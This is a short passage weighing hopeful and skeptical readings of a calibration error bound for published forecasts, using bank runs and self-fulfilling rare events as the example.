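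A skeptic can reply that the same bound allows a total error of 2,000 on each test, so if 300 of the 40,000 questions were about bank runs, all 300 forecasts could be completely wrong without violating it. The guarantee also covers only the published number. An alarming explanation published with it could help cause a run even if the forecast were perfectly calibrated.

The hopeful reading seems reasonable for frequent, similar questions with quick answers, such as whether a delivery will arrive on time. The skeptical reading seems right for rare events that a widely read forecast could help bring about, because a calibration test would have too few cases to detect a bias.
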